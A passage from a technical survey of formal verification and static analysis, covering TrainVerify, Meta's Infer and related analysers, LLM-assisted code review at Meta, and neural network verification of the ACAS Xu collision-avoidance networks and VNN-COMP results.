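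Suppose a model has to multiply two lists of four numbers pair by pair and add up the results. For (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), the answer is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. If two GPUs share the work, one gets 5 + 12 = 17 and the other gets 21 + 32 = 53. They then have to exchange and add their results. If a programmer leaves out the exchange, the first GPU continues with 17 instead of 70.

TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and checks that

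a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄)

for all possible values. It does this for a complete training step, including the calculations that update the model. In general, if f is the original calculation and g is the divided one, then g(x) must equal f(x) for every input x. When this fails, the tool can produce a counterexample.

A large model has too many numbers for Z3 to handle at once, so TrainVerify breaks the calculation into stages. If each stage gives equal outputs whenever its inputs are equal, the whole calculation does too. The tool also shrinks the tables of numbers within each stage. Every entry in the result of a matrix multiplication comes from the same formula applied to different inputs, so a small matrix can stand in for a large one. It can't be too small, because a mistake in the addition wouldn't show up in a sum with only one term. Lu and colleagues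 prove that, for the kinds of operations they define, a result for the small version extends to the full one.

TrainVerify took 8 hours to check a plan for training Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours to check one for training DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) on 2,048 GPUs. A Microsoft framework called nnScaler generated both plans for the experiment; they were not the ones Meta and DeepSeek used to train their models. The researchers also recreated 14 real bugs from the three frameworks in a smaller plan, and TrainVerify caught each one in under a minute.

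It also found new bugs in nnScaler. In one, the framework split a long text among several GPUs but did not split the numbers that mark each word's position, so each GPU processed its part as if it were the beginning of the text. nnScaler's developers confirmed this bug.

TrainVerify assumes exact arithmetic, but real GPUs round their results. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A correctly divided calculation can therefore differ slightly from the original, which makes it hard to distinguish rounding from a real bug in tests that compare the two. TrainVerify avoids this problem, but it can't detect rounding errors that harm training.

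The tool takes the original model as its specification, so it won't detect mistakes in that model. It doesn't check the low-level GPU programs, the libraries that send data between GPUs, or how they manage memory. It also needs a plan expressed as a graph, so it can't directly check Megatron-LM, a popular framework in which engineers write the division by hand.

Other researchers have since worked on related problems. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes several tools that use algebraic rules to check whether two calculations match, and presents a method for comparing versions of a model written in different frameworks.

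## Meta: static analysis of every code change

Most of the proofs at Amazon and Microsoft concern small, critical pieces of software, and someone had to write a specification for each. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, wanted to check tens of millions of lines of ordinary application code while thousands of programmers were changing it. Its best-known tool for this, Infer, applies reasoning from formal verification to static analysis. Infer looks for general kinds of error, such as crashes and memory leaks, so nobody has to specify what a particular program should do. But it can miss errors, so a clean result doesn't prove that the code is free of them.

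### From separation logic to Infer

Infer grew out of research on separation logic, which Amazon later used for its isolation engine. Calcagno, Distefano and O'Hearn, computer scientists at London universities, recount that they built prototype tools on this logic and founded a startup, Monoidics, in 2009. That year they and Hongseok Yang presented a paper on "bi-abduction", a way to analyse a program one piece at a time. Meta Research's *POPL 2019 Most Influential Paper Award* (2019) identifies that paper as the research behind Infer.

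In July 2013 Facebook agreed to buy some of Monoidics' assets and hire its team to look for bugs in mobile apps, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook acquires assets of UK software bug finder Monoidics* (2013). Bugs are harder to correct in apps than on a website. Facebook could update its website several times a day, but it released new versions of its apps weekly, and some users didn't install them, according to Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues' *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019). Facebook made Infer open source in 2015, and Amazon, Spotify and Mozilla have used it too.

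### Summarising one function at a time

Infer analyses each function separately and stores a summary of what it does. Take this function in C:

```c
int reset(int *p, int n) {
    if (n > 0)
        *p = 0;
    return n;
}
```

The third line writes 0 to the memory that p points to. If p is null, meaning that it points to nothing, the program crashes there. A simplified summary has three cases:

| When the function starts | What happens |
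|---|---|
| n is 0 or less | It returns n and leaves memory unchanged |
| n is above 0 and p points to a memory cell | It sets the cell to 0 and returns n |
| n is above 0 and p is null | It crashes |

Now suppose another function requests memory with C's malloc function, stores the pointer in q, and calls reset(q, 1). The summary of malloc has two outcomes, a new memory cell or, if no memory is left, null. The null outcome matches the last row of the table, so the tool can report a possible crash without analyzing the body of reset again.

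Bi-abduction builds these summaries. At each line or call, the tool compares its current description of memory with what the operation requires, and adds anything missing to the function's precondition. For example, the tool starts analyzing reset with no information about p, and at the third line it adds "p points to a memory cell" to the precondition of the safe case. The tool also identifies the memory that the operation doesn't touch, which separation logic lets it treat as unchanged.

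Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction* explains that when a programmer edits one function, the tool recomputes that function's summary and reuses the results for unchanged code. Infer took about 15 minutes on average to process a change, while analysing a whole app could take more than an hour.

Analysing code piece by piece doesn't guarantee speed. Francesco Logozzo, one of Meta's analysis experts, called the idea that it does a myth in a keynote (Logozzo, 2022). The summaries also have to stay small. A function with 20 yes-or-no branches can have about a million paths (2²⁰), so tools merge some cases or ignore some paths. They may also fail to summarise a function. At WhatsApp, engineers supplied some of the missing summaries from recorded runs of the program. *Supercharging Infer* (PLDI, 2024) reports that each added summary let Infer derive 2.1 more summaries on average.

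### Overnight lists and review comments

At first, Facebook ran Infer every night on its whole Android codebase. The team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

The team then ran Infer whenever a programmer submitted a change for review and posted any new issues as comments alongside those of human reviewers. The fix rate rose to over 70%. Developers explained that to act on a report from the nightly list, they had to drop their current work and recall other code, which might not be theirs. During review, they were already thinking about the code and had usually just written the part with the bug. By 2019 developers had resolved more than 100,000 issues that Infer had flagged.

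Distefano and colleagues stress that the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same in both cases. The bugs were different, however, because the nightly list covered code already in the app, where testing and use had probably exposed many of the worst problems. Google found signs of this effect when it surveyed its developers, who considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in checked-in code. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from reporting more important bugs, as well as from reporting them at a better time.

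Google had also started with a nightly list. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that few engineers used it. In a company-wide effort in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the FindBugs tool and fixed 640 (16%). Google then moved its most reliable checks into the compiler, where an error stops the build, and showed others during code review. Fewer than 10% of a review check's reports could be "effective false positives", which are reports that lead to no useful action by developers, even if the bug is real.

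The two companies disagreed about how deeply to analyze code. Google's widely used checks were fairly simple, and in 2018 it had no infrastructure for following a bug from one function to another across its two billion lines of code. Facebook considered this kind of analysis essential. In several categories, more than half of the bugs its developers fixed in 2017 involved more than one function. One bug Infer found in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, took 61 steps to explain and started in a function several calls away from the crash.

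### RacerD and the proof it gave up

RacerD, Infer's analyser for concurrent code, began as an attempt at full proof. It looks for data races, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. If two threads each add 1 to a counter at 5, both may read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost.

In early 2016 the team started work on a tool to prove that code had no such races. Ten months later, engineers working on Facebook's News Feed asked for help. They were about to split the Android app's work among several threads, which affected hundreds of classes written for a single thread. The proof tool was still a year away, so the team gave up on proving the absence of races and built a fast tool that would be useful sooner.

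RacerD infers which threads and locks protect each piece of memory, without requiring programmers to write this down. In one pattern from the app, only the main thread changes a counter, and it always holds a lock when it does. The main thread can safely read the counter without the lock because no other thread changes it, but other threads must take the lock before reading. RacerD accepts this code but reports a race if someone adds a method that lets another thread read the counter without the lock.

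Developers fixed more than 2,500 of these reports in the year to March 2018, and one Android engineer said the conversion would not have been feasible without Infer. The fix rate was only about 50%, but developers valued the reports because races are hard to debug. The team knew of no Android race that RacerD missed that year, except three it missed because of bugs in its own code. That is an impressive record for a tool with no guarantee, though some races may have gone undetected because they are hard to notice.

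### A logic for proving bugs

Infer's original logic was designed to prove that code has no bugs of a certain kind. When such a proof fails, the code may be wrong or the analysis may be too imprecise. Le, Raad and colleagues explain in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (2022) that Infer relied on rules of thumb to decide which failures to report. The team refined these rules using developers' reactions, but had no theory of why they worked.

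O'Hearn supplied one in *Incorrectness Logic* (2020). Let P be a condition on the program's starting state and post(P) the set of all states it can end in from there. The usual logic and O'Hearn's logic place opposite demands on the postcondition Q:

- To prove correctness, Q must include every possible result: post(P) ⊆ Q.
- To prove incorrectness, Q must include only possible results: Q ⊆ post(P).

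Suppose x is a non-negative integer, and a program replaces it with its remainder after division by 10. "x is between 0 and 100" is a valid postcondition for proving correctness, although it is much too broad. If the next line divides by x − 50, an analyser that relies on this postcondition will raise a false alarm. In incorrectness logic, "x is 7" is a valid postcondition because a starting value of 17 produces it. If the next line divides by x − 7, the program really can crash. But an analyser that uses only this postcondition would miss the possible crash if the next line divided by x − 3 instead.

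Loops also become easier, because a tool looking for a bug can try a few iterations and stop, without finding the invariant that a correctness proof needs. *Incorrectness Separation Logic* (Raad, Berdine and colleagues, 2020) combined incorrectness logic with separation logic so that it could handle memory piece by piece. Le and colleagues then built the analyser Pulse-X on this combination.

For null pointers, Pulse-X normally reports only what Le and colleagues call manifest bugs, which don't depend on how anyone calls the function containing them. The function that passes the result of malloc to the reset function has a manifest bug. The reset function has a latent bug, because it crashes only if a caller passes it a null pointer, which may never happen. Le and colleagues proved that, within their formal model, each manifest bug that Pulse-X reports either can really occur or is in code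 that never runs.

An OpenSSL maintainer at first dismissed one such report, saying that the function app_malloc stops the program rather than returning null. The tool's trace led to a different app_malloc, defined in another file, that could return null. The maintainer then accepted the bug and changed that function.

Le and colleagues also ran both tools on an old version of OpenSSL and checked which of the reported issues its developers had since fixed.

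| Tool | Issues reported | Since fixed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-X | 26 | 19 | 73% |
| Infer | 80 | 39 | 49% |

Pulse-X wasted less of the developers' time, but Infer found twice as many of the bugs they fixed, and only eight bugs appeared in both tools' lists. On a newer version of OpenSSL, Pulse-X reported 30 issues. The researchers judged 15 to be real, and OpenSSL's maintainers agreed on all 15. Another ten were probably false alarms, which the theorem doesn't rule out because the implementation relies on assumptions about the behaviour of some code it can't analyse. Meta used a slightly looser version of the same reporting rule in Pulse, a related analyser, and saw a fix rate of over 80%.

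### What a missing warning means

The version of Infer that Le and colleagues tested found only four of 15 OpenSSL bugs that Infer had found in the same code in 2015, and they couldn't explain why. Anyone who took the later result as a complete list of the bugs would have overlooked 11 known ones. Infer's website says the tool verifies selected properties of every code change in Meta's main apps, but that shouldn't be read as a claim of proof.

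This objection is serious at a security boundary, where an attacker needs only one missed bug. AWS's Block Public Access treats a storage bucket as public if the solver runs out of time, whereas Infer may report nothing when its analysis is inconclusive.

Facebook tolerated more false alarms when checking for security bugs. Its Zoncolan tool analysed more than 100 million lines of server code in under 30 minutes, tracing untrusted data to places where it could do harm. In one example, an attacker could put "../../users/delete_user/" where a form expected a member's ID, redirecting the form so that it deleted the user's account. Over six months, Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual security reviews or rewards for outside researchers, but fewer than the two combined. The team knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but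 missed.

O'Hearn defends the approach as "pay as you go" verification, which brings benefits before anyone has written full specifications and proofs. His argument is persuasive for most of Meta's code, since nobody had a practical way to prove 100 million lines correct while programmers made thousands of changes a day. But the approach is a poor substitute for proof in a system like Amazon's isolation engine, which is much smaller and enforces a security boundary.

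### Infer and language models since 2025

Meta has since removed the original bi-abduction checker on which it built Infer, and the release notes for version 1.3.0 (2026) direct users to Pulse instead. The release adds support for Python and Swift, and experimental support for Rust. Meta hasn't altogether abandoned the older method of overestimating a program's behaviour, since the release includes an option that combines overestimates with Pulse's underestimates.

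Meta's security engineers also use language models for work that static analysis did badly. They had built about 15 frameworks for Android that replace risky functions with safer versions, but moving old code to them by hand was too slow. According to NorthSec's *Teaching AI to Secure Code*, a summary of their 2026 talk, conventional static analysis took a lot of engineering and still wasn't precise enough. Meta (2025) reports that generative AI has sped up the migration.

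In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) suggest that language models could offer a flexible alternative to classical static analysis. They gave an AI agent two proposed fixes for the same bug and had it predict, without running the project's code, whether both would give the same test results. The agent had to fill in a template with its premises, the path each test would take through the code, and a conclusion. In one case, both fixes seemed to turn the year 476 into "76". By following the template, the agent found that one fix called a function named "format" that the project had redefined, so that fix would crash.

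With Claude Opus 4.5, this method was right on 93% of 200 pairs, compared with 87% for the same agent without the template. Newer models may well do better, but the template is in ordinary language, and no proof checker confirms what the agent writes in it. In some of the 14 wrong answers, the agent guessed what a function did from its name, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it.

Meta lets a language model help approve code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change written by a person had roughly doubled in length within a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Their system, RADAR, combines fixed rules, a score that predicts the risk of an incident, and a language model that reads the code. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Developers later reversed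 these changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. Much of that difference may come from selection, because RADAR approves only changes that look safe. By default, a change written by a person must be among the 5% with the lowest risk scores.

When static analysis finds an error in its code, Meta's coding agent, RACER, tries again, so some reports that once interrupted a developer now go to the agent instead.

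## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a small neural network

People write access policies, storage code and drivers as instructions that others can read, but a neural network contains thousands of numbers set by training, which no engineer can review one by one. For years, researchers have tested methods for verifying neural networks on the same example, a set of small networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

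ACAS Xu gives a new advisory every second. It can report "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, or tell the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees a second) or strongly (3 degrees a second). The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction it is in, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

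### From one table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score each advisory in a grid of situations. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after they thinned out the grid, the table covered 120 million situations with five scores each and needed more than 2 gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that this is too much for existing certified aircraft computers, on which they wanted to use less than 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

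They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking one up in the table. So they divided the table by the previous advisory (five options) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one has to run in any given situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

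The 45 networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified in *Reluplex* each have five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units in six layers. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Julian and colleagues later simulated 10 million encounters using slightly smaller networks. The rate of near mid-air collisions was about 1.45 per 10,000 encounters with these networks, compared with 1.47 with the table and 1.85 with their first set of 45 networks.

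These networks are research prototypes. ACAS Xu flew in tests on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, but it takes its decisions from the lookup table, so a proof about the networks doesn't cover the table. Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented", and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still treats the networks as approximations of the real system.

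### Stating the problem

A trained network is a function f that turns a list of inputs x into a list of outputs f(x). To verify it, an engineer describes a region X of inputs with linear inequalities and sets a linear condition on the outputs. The requirement is that

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies the condition.

Each ACAS Xu network scores the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. In the first property that Katz and colleagues checked, X contains every situation in which the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 10.6 miles) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The condition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. As with access policies, the tool looks for a counterexample, here an input in X that gives a score above 1,500.

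Earlier certification work on collision avoidance relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. The network's inputs vary continuously, so simulations always leave gaps between the tested points.

### Why each hidden unit doubles the cases

A hidden unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, sums the results, and adds a constant. It then applies a function called ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

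Once each unit is fixed as "active" (its sum is positive) or "inactive" (its sum isn't), the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But each unit can be in either state, so the number of cases doubles with every unit, and 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of them can't occur for any input, but a tool has to determine which.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. They did this by showing that a network can encode a SAT problem. Take the clause "a or b or c", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression

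1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results. If there are n clauses, the total can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies all of them. (A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) So a method that could verify every ReLU network in polynomial time could also solve every SAT problem in polynomial time.

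As with SAT, this result is about the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier.

### An example with two units

For x between −1 and 1, let

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose the requirement is that y is at most 1.5. The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and highest value for each part and combines them. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound doesn't prove the requirement, but it isn't a counterexample, because no x makes both terms equal to 1.

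Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem:

- For x from 0 to 1, the first term is at most 1 and the second is 0, so y is at most 1.
- For x from −1 to 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

The two halves cover every x, so the proof is complete. With 300 units, the difficulty is finishing a proof with as few splits as possible.

### Reluplex and Marabou: searching with a solver

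Reluplex, the 2017 tool, is an SMT solver with a theory of linear arithmetic and ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. Simplex starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects values that are outside their limits. Reluplex treats a unit's input sum and its output as separate variables, and temporarily allows them to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

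Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same function y as above. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0.

1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
2. The two units' outputs must add up to y, so it sets the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still 0, which doesn't match, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. This also makes x equal to 0.5.
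4. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

Every constraint now holds, and the tool never had to split a unit into its active and inactive cases. In the experiments, it split a unit only after repairing it five times. It also calculated progressively tighter limits on each unit's input, because a unit whose input can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split. Often, after it had split about 10% of the units, these limits determined the case for all the others.

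General solvers did far worse than Reluplex on eight simple questions about two of the networks. Z3 and CVC4, both of which Amazon was using for access policies by 2018, solved none within four hours. Two other SMT solvers solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Reluplex gained some of its speed by using floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, whereas SMT solvers normally use exact arithmetic. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

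Several of the same researchers later developed a successor, Marabou. One version of it produces independently checkable proofs, as cvc5 does, but these are demanding to produce. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested this version on the only four problem sets from an annual verification competition that it could reasonably scale to, including ACAS Xu.

### Linear bounds, then branches

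Other tools start by calculating what the network could output across the whole region. Interval arithmetic does this quickly but does not track how the units are related. Linear bound propagation keeps more of this information by bounding each unit's output between two linear functions.

For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms of y gives

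y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x and −x cancel, so this method proves that y is at most 1.5 without any split.

Straight-line bounds aren't always enough to prove a true requirement. Let w = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), again for x between −1 and 1. The highest value of w is 0.5, so it meets a requirement that w be at most 0.6. To prove this, the tool needs a line above the first term, such as (x + 1)/2, and a line below the second, which can be a(x − 0.5) for any a between 0 and 1. But even the best choice, a = 0.5, shows only that w is at most 0.75.

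Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem and calculating new bounds for each part. Here, it can split on the first unit:

- If the unit is inactive, x is at most 0. Both terms are 0, so w is 0.
- If the unit is active, x is at least 0 and the first term is simply x. With a = 1, the bound becomes x − (x − 0.5), so w is at most 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, which completes the proof. If one branch had failed, the tool would have split it again.

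The best-known tool of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The "alpha" part searches for the best slopes, like the slope a in the example. The "beta" part includes the conditions from each split, like "x is at least 0", when calculating the bounds. The tool runs these calculations on a GPU.

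The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds but never branches. It solved 49.5% of the ACAS Xu problems, so about half of them need more than these two steps.

### The same properties in 2017 and 2026

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on many networks and six on one network each. In the 171 checks, Reluplex proved the property 130 times, refuted it 36 times and ran out of time on five. The table compares its times with those of PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List that also combines bounds with branching. For properties 1 to 4, the 2017 Reluplex times are averages per solved network.

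| Property | Result in 2017 | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, 4 timed out | 2.7 hours | 1 to 3 seconds |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Refuted on 35 networks, proved on 1 | 38 minutes | Mostly about 1 second, at most 25 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: some turn | Proved on 42 networks | 11 minutes | 1 to 3 seconds |
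| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: some turn | Proved on 42 networks | 5 minutes | About 1 second |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved | 5.4 hours | 3 seconds |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | 50 hours | 10 seconds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out | No result | 2 seconds (refuted) |
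| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": the same again or "clear of conflict" | Refuted | 11 hours | 1 second |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | Proved | 28 hours | 2 seconds |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | Proved | 5.5 hours | 2 seconds |

Ladner and colleagues number their individual times without naming the properties, so the last column is based on the assumption that the numbers follow the properties' original order. The results fit this assumption well. For example, the only networks that fail properties 3 and 4 in 2026 are the three that Katz and colleagues left out when testing those properties.

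The competition poses 186 problems on the 45 networks, including a check of each of the first four properties on every network. Three tools (alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds, proving 139 and refuting 47. Better hardware explains only part of the speed-up since 2017. All three tools had GPUs, but nnenum also proved 139 problems within the limit without one.

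The refutations in 2017 exposed a mistake in the specification as well as a fault in a network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the specification was wrong. For property 8, the counterexample showed a network contradicting the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had also suggested this fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

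The two sets of results also seem to disagree about one network. If the order is right, the 2026 tools refuted property 2 on 34 of the 36 networks that Reluplex had tested and proved it on the other two, whereas Reluplex had refuted it on 35. Rounding errors in Reluplex could explain the difference, but so could a small change in how the competition states the property. The organisers also marked four answers from two newer tools, nnenum and ACT, as incorrect on these same small networks. They hope eventually to require checkable proofs from every tool that declares a property true.

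### From correct advisories to safe flight

Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, with the two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees a second can't prevent that. The proof shows that the network will order a turn, but not that the turn will prevent a collision. The proof covers only about one forty-millionth of the volume of valid inputs to each network.

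To find out whether the aircraft stay apart, researchers have to analyse the networks together with the aircraft's motion. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They began with every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether any of these states could follow from a safe start, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart.

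There are infinitely many combinations of position, speed and heading, so Bak and Tran analysed a version of the system that rounds these values to a grid before running the networks. The rounding could itself cause a collision, so they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occurred without rounding. These happened even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

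The ten properties are therefore useful checks, but a network that satisfied all of them could still guide an aircraft into a collision.

### Why this was a favourable case

Each of the five inputs is a distance, an angle or a speed, so an engineer can express "the intruder is straight ahead" as a few ranges of numbers. Nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian ahead" as ranges for the pixels of a camera image. Having few inputs also makes it practical to split the input region into smaller ones. Halving each of the five ranges gives 32 regions, whereas doing the same for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, would give 2³⁰⁷².

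Even with only five inputs, verification can take much longer when the region being checked is larger. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to a given input could change a network's advisory. For one starting point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to rule this out, but four hours when the allowed changes were ten times as large.

The other advantage was that the table supplied a specification. People often train a network because they can't write down the right answer for every input, but here the designers had already computed the right advisory for 120 million situations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design in which engineers divide the possible inputs into boxes along the table's grid lines, and a verification tool checks whether the network can contradict the table anywhere in each box. The aircraft carries the table's entries for the boxes that fail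 the check. In flight, the system looks for a stored entry first and runs the network only if it finds none.

A good enough specification may make the network unnecessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* represents the table's logic as a compact graph of yes-or-no decisions instead of a network. Engineers can check properties of this graph exactly, without a solver for neural networks.

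## Why larger learned components are hard to verify

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set during training). A network that recognises pedestrians or answers questions may have millions or billions of parameters and thousands of inputs, and there is usually no table of correct outputs to check it against.

### Local robustness

A car's camera system should report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one, but nobody can express "contains a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels. If someone could, the car might use that formula instead of the network. The requirement that an answer be harmless is no easier to formalize, since the harm often depends on who is asking and what they do next.

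Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker, local robustness, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call the most widely studied property. Take an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each input gets the same class as x₀.

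For images, ε is often 1/255, which lets each colour value move up or down by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 colour values, so up to 3³⁰⁷² images (about 10¹⁴⁶⁵) lie within that distance. They all look the same to a person, but the network's output may change because small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a network reports a pedestrian when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Moving each input by 1/255 in the worst direction lowers the sum by 3,072 × 0.1/255, or about 1.2, so if the sum was 1, the network no longer reports the pedestrian.

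A proof of local robustness shows that small changes to one image won't change the network's answer, but it doesn't show that the network can recognise pedestrians. A network that reports a pedestrian in every image would pass this check on any collection of pedestrian photos. The proof also doesn't cover the next photo of the same street. If a sharp edge moves one pixel to the left, some pixel values may jump from 0 to 255, which is far outside the range of changes the proof covers.

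Some researchers get closer to a real requirement by using a second network to define the images. Ladner and colleagues describe an example from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate must stay close to the original distance. The combined network has only five inputs, and the best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and refuting 12. But the proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, which may omit real ones such as a lorry at night.

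The competition's language problems use a similar shortcut. One of the two datasets contains users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, took the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and asked whether a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. Some counterexamples may be points that no real sentence produces, and a new wording may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

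### Network size

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026, when the main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Each tool ran on one rented machine with at most one GPU. The average time limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the set of problems. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, but its results varied widely between sets.

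| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Classify images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
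| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Classify images into 100 types | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Classify larger images (VGG16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of those allowed only a single pixel to change. The small transformers were much harder. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of their problems, but I would treat that result with caution. ACT came tenth overall, and false proofs would be hard to spot because the alpha-beta-CROWN team, which designed these problems, had left out those for which it could find counterexamples. On the traffic sign problems, the tools refuted some properties but proved none.

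The percentages also depend on which properties researchers choose to test. In the tests on small transformers and on 100 types of image, they first removed properties that a basic method could prove, so the tools would probably have done better on a random sample.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way. The two meant to withstand changes of 8/255 in each colour value classified only 57% to 58% of ordinary test images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the correct answer was robust for about 35%.

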